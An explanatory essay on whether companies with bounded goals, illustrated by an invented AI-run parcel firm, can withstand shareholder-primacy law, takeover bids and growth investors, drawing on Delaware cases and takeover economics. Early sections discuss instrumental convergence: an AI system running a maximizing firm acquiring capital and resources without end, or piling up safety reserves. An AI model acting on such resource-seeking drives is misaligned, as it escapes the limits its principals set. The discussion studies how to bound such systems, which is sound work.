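# Shareholder primacy, takeovers and growth financing as pressures on companies with bounded goals

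## What a bounded corporate goal is and who can change it

A company has a bounded goal when the people who control it have given it an aim that it can fully meet, after which more profit or growth adds nothing to that aim. A water company that exists to supply one town at a price that covers its costs has such a goal. Some writers call these goals satiable. A company can never fully meet a maximizing goal, because more profit, growth or value always serves it better. In *The Dumbest Business Idea Ever*, the law professor Stout (2013) recounts how most of the Anglo-American business world had settled on a maximizing goal, a higher share price, by the end of the twentieth century. The view behind that choice is shareholder primacy, which holds that directors must, or should, run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. A company with a bounded goal therefore deals with lawyers,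 bidders and investors who mostly expect a maximizing one, which raises the question of how long its goal would survive.

The difference between a bounded goal and a maximizing goal shows only once the company has hit its target. Suppose two delivery companies have each earned $10 million by the end of October. If the owners of one want only $10 million, its managers can turn away extra work, pay out whatever else comes in, or cut prices for the rest of the year. The other company has a maximizing goal, so its managers put the extra money into vans and a depot in the next city. In a bad year, when both fall short of $10 million, an outsider might not be able to tell them apart.

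The economist Herbert Simon used the term "satisficing" for stopping at "good enough." *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies computer models of choice in which the target is a range of acceptable outcomes, and reaching that range changes behavior. It also found that the model's exploration does not settle when the satisfaction level is too high. Something similar should hold for companies. If a region can never yield more than $8 million, an order to earn $10 million gives managers a standing reason to look outside it, so the bound does not limit their search.

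Stout recommends satisficing to corporate boards, but her version is looser than a bounded goal. She writes that once a company is profitable, it can turn to other goals, including future growth, so a board could follow her advice and never stop expanding.

### Northport Parcel

Northport Parcel is an invented example of an AI-run firm. AI systems make most of its operating and strategic decisions, under a mandate (a set of instructions) from the people who control it. The mandate is to deliver parcels in one region, earn $10 million a year and not expand. Run that way, the company is worth $100 million, because investors who want a 10% annual return would pay that much for a steady $10 million a year.

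Northport would expand under a mandate to maximize profit. It would have a 7.5% chance of becoming worth $2 billion and would otherwise be worth nothing, so its expected value would be 0.075 × $2 billion = $150 million. Expansion would also do $60 million of harm to outsiders, which the $150 million excludes because the owners do not pay for it.

Northport's mandate bounds both the firm's aim, with a $10 million target, and its permitted activities, with a single region and a ban on expansion. Founders can also bound what investors receive, usually with a return cap. Under a cap of ten times the investment, an investor who puts in $5 million can take out at most $50 million. Northport has no return cap, so if its shareholders sell their shares for $120 million, they keep the whole gain.

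Any of these bounds can exist without the others. A delivery company that may operate in only one county can still maximize its profit there by charging customers as much as they will bear and paying drivers as little as it can. A company with a return cap can grow without limit and send the surplus to a charity. So evidence that one sort of bound has lasted is only weak evidence that the others can.

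### Why people propose bounded goals for AI-run firms

The safety case starts from Bostrom's (2012) argument in *The Superintelligent Will* that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis, and his examples include self-preservation, better technology and acquiring resources. A company with a maximizing mandate can always use another million dollars, another warehouse or another data center, so a capable system pursuing that mandate never has reason to stop acquiring them. Under Northport's mandate, such a system seems to reach a point every year where it does have reason to stop.

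Bostrom himself gave the standard caveat in a footnote. An agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could make them, then use more resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent will keep checking if doing so has no downside and it has nothing better to do.

The corporate equivalent of endless checking is building an ever-larger safety margin. Suppose Northport's system maximizes only the chance of earning $10 million this year, that the chance stands at 99%, and that each extra $1 million in reserve halves the risk of falling short. The first extra million then raises the chance by 0.5 percentage points, and the tenth by about 0.001. The gain never reaches zero, so the system keeps accumulating reserves. If the mandate also subtracts 0.1 percentage points for each extra million, the system stops after three, because the fourth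 would add only about 0.06.

The ban on expansion also matters because Northport's target renews every January. Operating in a second region would protect next year's $10 million from a slump in the first. If the mandate limited the goal but not the company's activities, the system would have a defensible reason to grow, even though growth itself adds nothing to its goal.

Loose drafting can also remove the bound. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, argues that a single preference that can never be fully satisfied makes an AI system with many preferences insatiable overall. A goal that the system can never be certain it has met has the same effect. If Northport's instructions also said "and keep customers as happy as possible", the firm would have a maximizing goal again.

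Philosophers dispute how far the underlying thesis goes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argued that neither the informal argument for it nor the mathematical theorems establish a version strong enough to support the claim that power-seeking AI poses a significant existential risk. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubted that it predicts much. He argued that one cannot always tell which of an agent's options carries more power without knowing its final goals. He thought the thesis was more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

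A parcel company is not in that position, and the case for bounding its goal does not require it to be. Tarsney's difficulty comes from not knowing the final goal, but a profit-maximizing firm's goal is public and is very nearly money itself. The modest claim that such a firm's managing system has a continuing reason to gather capital therefore seems to withstand both critics' objections. Their doubts about how much danger follows from that do have force, though.

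### Limits in nineteenth-century charters

Bounded companies are an old idea. American states once routinely wrote limits into the charter, the document that brings a corporation into legal existence. For most of the nineteenth century, a business usually needed a special act of the state legislature to get a charter. *The Period of the Special Charter*, a historical study from the National Bureau of Economic Research, dates the end of that practice in most states to about 1875. General incorporation laws, which let anyone who met fixed conditions form a corporation, gradually replaced special acts. According to the historians Lamoreaux and Novak, most of the early general laws contained many restrictions because people feared that the wealthy would use the corporate form to entrench their advantages.

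Justice Brandeis (1933) catalogued many of these restrictions in *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis*, his dissent in *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee*. A 1931 Florida law charged a license fee for each store. The fee rose with the number of stores under one owner, and rose further if the stores were in more than one county. Chain-store companies sued. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted the rising scale but struck down the extra charge for operating across county lines. Brandeis would have upheld that charge too. He reasoned that a state that could refuse corporations the right to do local business could also charge them for it, and he went through the old statutes to show that states had long restrained corporate size.

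The statutes limited several things at once:

- Capital. New York at first let some businesses raise no more than $100,000 and others no more than $50,000. Its general ceiling was $2 million until 1881 and $5 million until 1890. Massachusetts held manufacturers to $500,000 until 1871 and to $1 million until 1899.
- Purpose. Early general laws allowed incorporation only for listed kinds of business, such as transportation, banking, insurance and manufacturing. Permission to incorporate for any lawful purpose was uncommon before 1875.
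- Lifespan. Until about the same date, a charter generally ran for 20, 30 or 50 years.
- Debt and ownership. States capped what a corporation could borrow, and did not let one corporation hold shares in another, so nobody could build a holding company.

Nearly all of these are bounds on size and activities. A New York manufacturer at its capital ceiling was still free to make as much profit as it could from that capital. Stout, drawing on work by Henry Hansmann and Mariana Pargendler, gives better evidence of bounded aims. She writes that investors in many early road, canal, railroad and bank companies were usually customers too, and that they set the companies up to provide good service at a reasonable price. That makes sense, since a merchant who owns shares in the canal that carries his grain gains little from a higher toll that he pays himself.

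States dropped the limits because a company could get its charter in one state and do business in another. New Jersey let corporations own shares in other corporations and operate entirely outside the state. Companies moved their charters there, and New York lost the fees and control that came with them. New York loosened its law in 1890. In 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric with terms like New Jersey's, reasoning that the company would otherwise go to New Jersey, and the legislature loosened the law again that year. Companies still went to New Jersey, which chartered 1,336 corporations with more than $2 billion of total authorized capital in the first seven months of 1899. New York revised its law once more in 1901. "The race was one not of diligence but of laxity," Brandeis wrote. In his view, the large states gave up the limits because they thought keeping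 them was futile, not because they thought the limits were bad.

Brandeis was arguing for a result, and his own dates suggest a slower and less uniform race than his phrase does. Missouri kept its capital ceiling until 1927, more than thirty years after New Jersey loosened its rules. Michigan raised its ceiling in steps from $100,000 to $50 million before dropping it in 1921, according to the full opinion published by the U.S. Supreme Court. Lamoreaux and Novak add that states, and later the federal government, turned to regulating companies through special commissions and taxes, including Florida's store fee. Still, a limit that one state imposes binds only the companies that cannot conveniently leave.

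Companies are no longer bounded by default. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a charter need only state that the company may engage in "any lawful act or activity", and the company lasts forever unless its charter sets an end date. Founders may still write in express limits on purpose, powers or lifespan, which the company's own people can later reconsider.

### Who can change Northport's mandate

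Those people are Northport's principals, meaning its directors, any controlling owner and, through votes or contracts, its other investors. The AI systems that run the firm are not among them. The Delaware Code (2024) requires every director to be a natural person, so if Northport has a Delaware charter, its directors are human, however little they do from day to day. The principals could change the mandate in four ways.

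1. A board resolution. The board directs the company's business, and *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide to its corporate law, describes business decisions as generally the board's to make, with stockholder consent needed only for some major transactions. If Northport's bound exists only in the instructions to its AI systems, the directors can rewrite it at a single meeting.

2. A charter vote. If the founders wrote the bound into the charter, the Delaware Code requires the board to propose the change and, in the ordinary case, holders of a majority of the outstanding shares to approve it. Shares that nobody votes count against the proposal: if 30% of them stay silent, it needs more than 71% of the rest. Neither side can act alone, as Open Casebook, a law teaching text, points out, and stockholders cannot start the process themselves.

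3. A sale of control. Each share carries one vote under the Delaware Code unless the charter provides otherwise. Someone who buys most of Northport's shares can, under ordinary voting rules, choose its directors, have them propose an amendment and then vote it through. The shareholders who sold never voted on the mandate. They only accepted a price.

4. A financing contract. A lender or new investor can make money conditional on a plan to expand. The company can also amend its charter to create a new class of stock with rights superior to those of the existing shares, which may give the newcomers a lasting say over the mandate.

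The second route is slower than the first. The third can combine them, since whoever buys control of the company ends up with both the board seats and the votes.

Three pressures could lead the principals to use these powers. Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty and care, and they may come to believe that this duty forbids them to turn down profit. A bidder who thinks Northport would be worth more without its bound has a reason to buy the company and remove the bound. If Northport needs outside capital, some investors, especially venture capital funds, may be willing to fund only growth.

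## Whether the law lets directors pursue a bounded goal

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can usually keep a bounded goal, because courts rarely disturb a business decision that has some plausible link to what the shares will be worth. Directors get into trouble when they openly say that shareholder value is not their aim and then use their powers against a shareholder who disagrees. They lose most of their freedom once they decide to sell the company for cash. Anyone judging a particular company can work through four questions:

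1. Is it a conventional for-profit corporation, or does its charter set some other purpose?
2. Does it have minority shareholders who might object?
3. Have the directors tied the goal to the long-run value of the shares, or have they openly rejected that value?
4. Are they selling the company for cash, or handing control to a new owner?

Whether directors can pursue a bounded goal depends largely on the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess informed, good-faith decisions by directors who have no conflict of interest. To overcome the rule, a shareholder has to show that most of the directors had a personal stake in the decision, did not inform themselves, or acted in bad faith. Otherwise, the decision stands as long as it has some rational business purpose.

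### Whose benefit directors serve

Vice Chancellor Laster of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, set out the default duty in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a case about Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued and argued that most of Meta's shareholders also own shares in many other companies, so directors who owe them a duty must consider the whole economy. He claimed that Meta had raised its own profit by pushing costs onto everyone else. He noted that the board cited $5 billion of spending on safety, while Meta spent more than $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021.

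Laster dismissed the claim. He held that directors owe their duties to the company and to its shareholders as investors in that one company. Those duties do not cover shareholders' interests as employees, customers or owners of other shares.

After subtracting the $60 million of harm to outsiders, an expanded Northport is worth $90 million, compared with $100 million for the bounded firm. An investor who owned a share of everything would bear that harm through other holdings, and so would want Northport to stay as it is. But Northport's directors cannot use that preference to justify the bound, because they owe a duty to investors only as holders of Northport shares.

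McRitchie wanted the court to compel directors to consider harm outside the company, so Laster did not have to decide how much profit directors may choose to give up. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) interprets the case as leaving such choices to directors, as long as shareholders accept them. Laster also wrote that founders who want a different duty can put one in the charter.

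The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law carry weight in American courts, describes the default similarly. Its restatement of corporate governance law, in a provision its members approved in 2022, defines a corporation's objective as enhancing its economic value, within the law, for the benefit of its shareholders. In pursuing that objective, a company may consider employees, customers, suppliers and the community. In states whose statutes let directors weigh those groups' interests, the objective can extend to benefiting them. The restatement also allows any corporation to spend a reasonable amount on public welfare, whether or not the spending pays. Northport, a company worth $100 million, gives up an expected $50 million by keeping its bound, which would be hard to defend as a reasonable amount.

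British law has a similar default but a clearer way to depart from it. Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members (the shareholders). They must have regard to the long term, employees, suppliers, customers, the community and the environment. But where a company's purposes include something other than its members' benefit, the directors' duty is to achieve those purposes. If Northport were British, its constitution could state that it exists to serve one region, and its directors would then have a duty to pursue that purpose.

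### What minority shareholders can demand

If one person owns all of a solvent company, nobody can complain that it earns too little. This is true even if the company has creditors, because Delaware directors owe them nothing beyond their contracts while the company can pay its debts. Once the company has outside shareholders, they can complain about low earnings.

Henry Ford owned 58% of the Ford Motor Company in 1916, and brothers John and Horace Dodge owned 10%. According to the statement of facts in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the company had earned about $60 million in the year to July 1916 and had paid $41 million in special dividends between 1911 and 1915. Ford then declared that the special dividends would stop. Shareholders would get $1.2 million a year, and the rest would go into a bigger plant and more jobs. He also cut the price of a car from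 $440 to $360, although the company had never been able to make enough cars to meet demand. The Dodges sued for a dividend and for an order to stop the expansion.

Justice Ostrander (1919) wrote that a business corporation is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of the stockholders," and that directors may choose the means to that end but may not change it. Ford's testimony gave him the impression that Ford thought the company made too much money. The court upheld the order to pay a special dividend, which American Car Historian's *The Dodge Brothers and Henry Ford, Part 3* puts at $19,275,385.

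The trial judge had also blocked the expansion, but the Michigan Supreme Court reversed that part of the ruling. "The judges are not business experts," Ostrander wrote, and he noted that Ford could raise the price again at any time. The company could pay for roughly $24 million of planned building and still have nearly $30 million in cash and bonds. Ford therefore had to share the spare cash with shareholders, but he could go ahead with the expansion and keep the price low.

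The court's remedy should reassure a bounded company more than the opinion's language does. Ford was trying to grow, and the Dodges wanted him to build less and pay out more. The court made Ford pay a dividend, which Northport already does if it pays out its $10 million every year. But Ostrander also wrote that directors have no discretion to reduce profits in order to benefit other people, and a shareholder could quote that against a board that forgoes profit.

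Roe (2021), in *Dodge v. Ford*, notes that the opinion as a whole supports shareholder primacy less strongly than that passage suggests. He also doubts that Ford was being charitable. By Roe's account, Ford had about 90% of the relevant car market and needed cash for the huge River Rouge factory, which would help him keep it. He paid workers $5 a day, an extraordinary wage at the time, to keep unions out and the assembly line running. Roe thinks Ford had a sound commercial case but could not make it in court without antagonizing his workers and customers. If Roe is right, Ford lost partly because he told the judges he was acting for the public's benefit when he also had a commercial reason.

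### What happened when craigslist's directors rejected maximizing

The classified-ads website craigslist came much closer to a bounded goal than Ford. Chancellor Chandler (2010), in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, described it as a for-profit Delaware company with about 34 employees that ran nearly all its ads for free, charging only for job postings in certain cities and apartment listings in New York. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, thought of it as a community service. A third shareholder, Phillip Knowlton, had pressed them since 2002 to charge for more of the site, and in 2004 he sold his shares to the auction company eBay. eBay paid $32 million in total for the deal, including $8 million each to Newmark and Buckmaster.

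After the sale, eBay held 28.4% of craigslist, Newmark 42.6% and Buckmaster 29%. Newmark and Buckmaster had agreed to vote together, so they controlled the company. eBay's contract allowed it to compete with craigslist, but if it did, it would lose its right to block changes to the charter. eBay launched a rival site, Kijiji, in the United States in June 2007. On January 1, 2008, Newmark and Buckmaster responded with three measures.

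| Measure | Effect on eBay | Test the court applied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison pill | It could not buy more shares or sell its stake as one block | Enhanced scrutiny: directors must show a genuine threat and a reasonable response | Court rescinded it |
| Share issue | Its stake fell from 28.4% to 24.9% | Entire fairness: directors must prove a fair price and fair dealing | Court rescinded it |
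| Staggered board | It lost the power to elect one of the three directors | Business judgment rule | Court upheld it |

A poison pill lets a board dilute any shareholder whose stake passes a set limit, so a bidder must win over the board or replace it by vote. *Corporate Purposes in a Free Enterprise System* (2012), a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes craigslist's version. Each share carried a right to buy two new shares for $0.00005 apiece. The rights would take effect if eBay bought even another 0.01% of the company, or if an outsider acquired more than 15%.

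Newmark and Buckmaster said they feared that after both of them died, eBay might buy shares from their heirs, take control and start charging for everything. Chandler found instead that they had adopted the pill to punish eBay for competing, and that they had not studied any alternative strategy. They had also made no serious attempt to prove that craigslist's culture earned money for its shareholders. He accepted that free ads might be essential to the business because they attracted the users New York apartment brokers paid to reach, but he called that a sales tactic any company might use.

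Chandler also refused to accept, as a reason for a pill, a policy that admittedly does not seek to maximize the company's economic value for its stockholders. Because Newmark and Buckmaster had chosen a for-profit form and taken eBay's money, they had to promote the company's value for its stockholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. He added that the pill would fail even if the culture deserved protection, because the two men could keep the site free as long as they held a majority, whatever eBay did with its shares.

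The share issue failed for the more ordinary reason that its terms were unfair. craigslist offered shareholders one new share for every five on which they gave it a right of first refusal, meaning the right to match any outside offer. *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, a summary of the ruling by the law firm Potter Anderson, explains that Newmark and Buckmaster gave up almost nothing because they already had to offer their shares to each other first. eBay could sell to anyone, so it had to accept either shares that were harder to sell or a smaller percentage of the company.

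Chandler upheld craigslist's staggered board, even though it meant eBay could no longer be sure of electing a director. craigslist used cumulative voting, which lets a shareholder put all its votes behind one candidate. When n seats are open together, a holder with just over 1/(n + 1) of the votes can be sure of filling one. For three seats that is about 25%, and eBay had 28.4%. The new rules opened one seat a year, which raised the threshold to about 50%. Chandler held that keeping a competitor out of confidential board discussions was a rational business purpose, and that Delaware law does not entitle a minority shareholder to a seat. Newmark and Buckmaster had told the same court that craigslist should not be about maximizing stockholder wealth, but they had a commercial reason for the staggered board, so the business judgment rule protected them.

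eBay never sued to make craigslist earn more. Its complaint had seven counts. Two concerned agreements to cover the directors' legal costs, which the court dismissed, and the other five attacked the three measures. The note in H2O's *eBay Domestic Holdings Inc. v. Newmark*, from an online casebook, asks students whether eBay could have successfully sued for what it ultimately wanted. It probably could not. Ostrander had listed prices and wages among the details that belong to directors, even while he was ruling against Ford. The two men's frank testimony would have made the case closer than usual, but eBay left court with its stake restored and craigslist's ads as free as before.

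Scholars disagree about how far Chandler's broadest statements reach. *Corporate Purposes in a Free Enterprise System* accepts the result on the pill but attacks the suggestion that every for-profit company must maximize value. It imagines a company, megslist, whose charter commits it to maximizing value except that its employees will work only three days a week. An investor, zBay, agrees to that term before buying in. Read strictly, Chandler's words would still void it. The comment argues that maximizing should at most be a default that the parties can change, and Laster's later remarks about charters support that reading. *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017) argues more narrowly that the decision depended on unusual features that craigslist and similar companies could have avoided. craigslist's most avoidable mistake was probably not having a charter term that stated its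 values when eBay invested.

### Why a quiet bound usually survives

Most bounded companies will never give a court that much evidence. Suppose a delivery company's directors turn down a second depot because they dislike debt and expect service to slip. A shareholder who thinks the depot would be profitable has no case without evidence that the directors had a conflict of interest, were uninformed or acted in bad faith. Chandler wrote that, under the business judgment rule, the court will not question a rational judgment that higher wages, charitable gifts or a particular culture will eventually promote stockholder value.

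Even the theory that shareholders want more risk does not help the plaintiff much. In *Joy v. North*, a 1982 federal appeals case that Laster discusses, Judge Ralph Winter observed that diversified shareholders may prefer the riskier course because gains on some stocks offset losses on others. He gave this as a reason for courts to leave risky decisions alone, and did not suggest that directors must take every gamble with a good expected return.

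Laster distinguishes the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a court uses to decide whether they have failed. A director can fall short of the standard of conduct and still pass the court's test. The long argument over whether directors must maximize is largely about how to interpret that difference.

Stout argued that the law permits directors to pursue goals other than maximum profit. She described *Dodge v. Ford* as an old Michigan case whose famous passage the court did not need for its result, and argued that modern courts routinely let directors give up profit for the sake of others. In her view, a duty that courts do not enforce is not a duty to maximize profit. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, disagreed in his 2015 article *The Dangers of Denial*, arguing that directors must treat stockholder welfare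 as the end and may serve other groups only as a means to it. He accepted that the business judgment rule gives directors a great deal of discretion, but thought it misleading to tell people that this discretion amounts to a different duty.

The law professor Stephen Bainbridge sides with Strine on the duty to maximize shareholder wealth. *Corporate Purposes in a Free Enterprise System* quotes his textbook, which calls the duty well settled, and cites an earlier article in which he defended it as a default that most parties would choose. The paper lists Stout and her co-author Margaret Blair among the scholars who reject the duty even as a default.

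Strine and Bainbridge describe what Delaware judges say more accurately than Stout does. Chandler's opinion supports them, as does Laster's, which states that good faith requires directors subjectively to seek to maximize the firm's value for its stockholders. Stout better predicts what will happen to a board that doesn't disclose its philosophy. Whether the disagreement matters for a bounded goal depends on what the directors sincerely believe. Directors who keep the company in one region because they think this will make its shares most valuable comply under every account, while those who do so because further profit adds nothing to the company's aim comply only under Stout's.

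This makes the law's protection less durable than it looks. Directors have an incentive to defend the bound as good business, and may come to rely on that defense. If a neighboring region then becomes plainly profitable and safe to enter, their own argument will favor entering it.

### When the company is for sale

The business judgment rule protects a bound much less once the directors decide to sell the company. Laster recounts the leading case, the Delaware Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *Revlon*. Pantry Pride proposed a friendly deal to Revlon, the cosmetics maker. Revlon's chief executive refused, and its board adopted a poison pill. Pantry Pride then made a hostile bid at $47.50 a share, and the board responded by buying back 10 million shares in exchange for notes, a form of debt. Pantry Pride raised its bid in steps to $56.25. The board then agreed to sell to the private equity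 firm Forstmann Little for $57.25, on terms that would discourage higher bids. Forstmann had also promised to support the notes, whose market value had fallen.

The Supreme Court approved the early defenses because Pantry Pride was offering too little at that stage and the directors were still protecting a company that would continue. Once the directors agreed to sell, they became "auctioneers" whose task was to get stockholders the best price, and they breached their duty of loyalty by ending the auction partly for the noteholders' sake. *Revlon Duties* (2022), a guide by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes the current rule as a duty to take reasonable steps to get the best price available. The duty applies to a sale of the company or another change of control, but normally not to a merger paid for in the shares of a company with no controlling owner.

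Directors who have decided to sell a bounded company for cash therefore cannot favor a buyer on the grounds that it would keep the bound. If one bidder offers $110 million and promises to stay in the region, and another offers $120 million on equally certain terms and plans to expand, the directors have to prefer the second.

*Revlon* does not determine when directors must sell a company, though discussions of Twitter are often unclear about this. In April 2022 Elon Musk offered $54.20 a share for Twitter, or about $44 billion. The board adopted a poison pill, then agreed to the deal ten days later. The law professor Stavros Gadinis discussed the sale in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report (Ortutay, 2026). He supposed that Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police the public square, but said that refusing his offer would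 have breached their fiduciary duties because it was so far above what their advisers said the company was worth.

That is too strong as a general rule about cash bids, but it seems right on Gadinis's own assumptions. Directors may turn down a premium if they believe in good faith that the shares are worth more. Chandler's own survey of the cases lists an underpriced bid as a proper reason for a pill, and in 2011 the Court of Chancery let the directors of Airgas, a gas supplier, keep theirs against an all-cash offer they considered too low. Gadinis assumed that Twitter's directors did not have this reason. If they agreed with their advisers about the price, their only remaining reason to resist was their view of Musk, and they would have needed to connect it to shareholder value. A pill justified only by concern for public debate would probably have failed, as craigslist's did. Without a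 pill, the directors could have refused to sign anything, but Musk could still have made a tender offer, which is a public offer to buy shares directly from shareholders at a stated price.

### Who can still sue

Delaware and Texas have recently made it harder for shareholders to bring these cases. Delaware's legislature amended its corporate statute in March 2025, and the state's Supreme Court rejected a constitutional challenge to the changes in 2026. Most deals between a company and its controlling shareholder are now safe from a fairness challenge if either a committee of disinterested directors or the disinterested shareholders properly approve them. Deals that take a company private need both approvals. The amendments also narrow the records a shareholder can inspect before suing, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board materials.

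The craigslist share issue would probably still fail. The new approval route requires a committee of at least two disinterested directors, which craigslist could not have formed because Newmark and Buckmaster held two of its three board seats. A vote would have left the decision to eBay. The limits on inspection matter more to a company with a bounded goal. A shareholder who suspects that the directors have stopped pursuing shareholder value will find it harder to get the emails in which they said so, and carefully written minutes will become more important.

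Texas went further in May 2025, when it wrote the business judgment rule into statute for companies listed on a stock exchange and for others that opt in. A shareholder suing the directors of one of these companies must now allege specific facts and prove something like fraud or intentional misconduct. Listed companies, and some others with at least 500 shareholders, may also set a minimum stake, of up to 3%, for suing on the company's behalf. In a company worth $100 million, 3% is $3 million of stock. eBay would easily have met that minimum, but most individual investors would not.

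The changes don't favor bounded goals. They equally protect directors who turn down growth and directors who drop a bound that some shareholders supported. Directors' basic duty in Delaware is still the one Chandler and Laster described.

### Northport's answers

If Northport is an ordinary Delaware corporation with some outside shareholders and no special purpose in its charter, its directors owe the usual duty, and there are people who can enforce it.

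The answer to the third question depends on the reasons the directors record. The mandate could be a cautious business plan, since expansion has a 92.5% chance of leaving the company worth nothing and a board could reasonably refuse that risk. The directors might also doubt the odds. Expansion has a higher expected value than the bounded plan only if its chance of success is above 5%, because 0.05 × $2 billion = $100 million, the value of the bounded plan. Nobody could prove that the chance is 7.5% and not 4%, so a court would almost certainly leave the estimate to directors who had studied it. They would be much more exposed to a legal challenge if their minutes accepted the $150 million figure and said that the company had no use for more money. Even then, none of the four cases gives a shareholder a precedent for an order to expand. The main legal risk would arise if the directors used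 a pill or a share issue to defend the mandate, because a court would then examine their reasons.

A takeover bid is harder for the directors to deal with. Suppose someone offers $120 million in cash for a company whose shares are worth $100 million under its bounded plan. The directors have no duty to sell just because the offer is higher, and they can refuse if they believe the shares are worth more. But the only figure above $120 million they could point to is the $150 million expected from expansion, which they have told the company's managers not to pursue.

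## How much a bidder gains by removing the bound

Northport is worth $100 million with its bound and $150 million without it, so a bidder who removes the bound has $50 million of extra value to split with the sellers. At a price of $120 million, the sellers gain $20 million and the bidder gains $30 million. Whether anyone can buy the company at that price depends on what shareholders expect one another to do and on how the board can respond.

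### A low share price as an opportunity

In 1965 the law professor Henry Manne argued that a company's share price reflects how well its managers run it. If they run it badly, the price falls below what better managers could achieve, and an outsider can buy the shares, replace the managers and profit as the price recovers. *Maximum Maximization*, a blog post, applies this to a company that deliberately limits its profit. In its example, a monopoly earns $50 million a year but could earn $100 million. At 5% interest, its current earnings make it worth $1 billion. A raider buys 50.1% of the shares for $501 million, fires the chief executive and maximizes profit, which doubles the value of the stake. On this account, a listed company that keeps its prices low out of kindness is as exposed to a takeover as one with lazy managers.

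The threat of a takeover can remove the bound without a bid, because directors who fear losing their jobs may drop it themselves. Fox and Patel (2026), in *Socially-Minded Investors and Corporate Behavior*, point out that managers who mainly want pay and status already have reason to run day-to-day operations for profit. The threat therefore matters most to managers who limit profit for the sake of other people, and the directors of a bounded company may be such managers.

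Takeover pressure doesn't always favor growth. Jensen's *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) concerns managers who have more cash than good investments and make their firms too big instead of paying the cash out. If Northport pays out its $10 million every year, a raider seeking to stop such overexpansion has nothing to correct. Fox and Patel add that pressure for a higher share price discourages bad investments, which can even help investors who want a harmful industry such as oil exploration to shrink. Likewise, if the chance of success were below the 5% break-even point, a bidder would gain nothing by lifting Northport's ban on expansion.

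The bidder's $30 million gain is also an average over very different outcomes. After paying $120 million, the bidder has a 7.5% chance of gaining $1.88 billion and a 92.5% chance of losing the whole price. A fund that made 20 such independent purchases would have about a 21% chance of losing on all of them. The price also leaves little room for error, since the bidder loses money on average if the true chance of success is below 6%. The most likely buyer is therefore a large, diversified one that trusts its own estimate of that chance.

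### Why shareholders may hold out for more

Suppose Northport has a million shares, each worth $100, spread among thousands of small shareholders. A bidder offers $120 a share on condition that a majority sell. A shareholder who expects the bid to succeed knows that her share will be worth $150 once the bidder removes the bound, so she keeps it. If everyone reasons this way, nobody sells for less than $150. At that price the bidder loses money, because it gains nothing on the shares and still has to pay its lawyers and bankers.

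In *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, Grossman and Hart (1980) rejected the common belief that a widely held company is vulnerable to a takeover whenever its managers neglect shareholders' interests. They argued that shareholders can free ride on the raider's improvements, which severely limits the raider's profit. The raider in the blog post would face the same problem, because shareholders who understood the plan would want about $1 billion for the stake, not $501 million.

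This offers a bounded company only limited reassurance, because bidders have several ways around it. A bidder could quietly buy 10% of Northport for $10 million before announcing a bid, then pay the full $150 a share for the rest. Its whole profit would be the $5 million gain on the shares it bought early. Burkart, Gromb and Panunzi (1998), in *Why Higher Takeover Premia Protect Minority Shareholders*, studied a bidder who can also divert some of the company's resources to itself after winning control. If the bidder has no early stake, this diversion is its only source of profit. It then buys only as many shares as it needs for control, because owning more would make it bear more of the cost of the diversion.

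Grossman and Hart's result also depends on the assumption that a bid succeeds only if everyone could have predicted its success. *Takeover Bids below the Expected Value of Minority Shares* drops this assumption and finds that shareholders do not always hold out for the full value. It deals in particular with unconditional bids, in which the bidder buys whatever shares people offer, even if it fails to win control.

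A bidder can also make holding out costly with a freeze-out. Once it has control, it merges the company into another one and forces the remaining shareholders to take cash. If it can pay them less than its original offer, shareholders have a reason to accept that offer while it is open.

### Why shareholders who care about harm may still sell

One might hope that shareholders who care about the $60 million of harm would refuse to sell. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, explain why many of them would sell anyway. In their model, a company chooses between a clean action and a dirty one. The dirty action earns more but does damage, d, to outsiders. Each shareholder puts a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on social effects, and a weight of 1 − λ on her own money. If she owns a fraction α of the shares and feels responsible for the choice,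 she values the two actions as follows:

- Clean: α × clean profit
- Dirty: (1 − λ) × α × dirty profit + λ × α × (dirty profit − d), which simplifies to α × (dirty profit − λd)

Her stake α appears in both lines and cancels out, so she votes for the clean action if λ is greater than the extra profit from the dirty action divided by the damage. Hart and Zingales's example has the same proportions as Northport, with $100 of clean profit, $150 of dirty profit and $60 of damage. In a vote on policy, a Northport shareholder would keep the bound only if her λ exceeded (150 − 100)/60 = 5/6. This standard is demanding because she must be willing to give up $50 of her own money to spare strangers $60 of harm.

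Treating "clean" as "bounded" extends Hart and Zingales's model beyond what they wrote about, and the extension works only where the bound prevents harm. If Northport's expansion did no harm, or less than $50 million of it, every shareholder would vote for it, however public-spirited they were, because the extra profit would exceed the damage. A founder who bounds a company for some other reason, such as a dislike of bigness, can expect no help from shareholders like those in the model.

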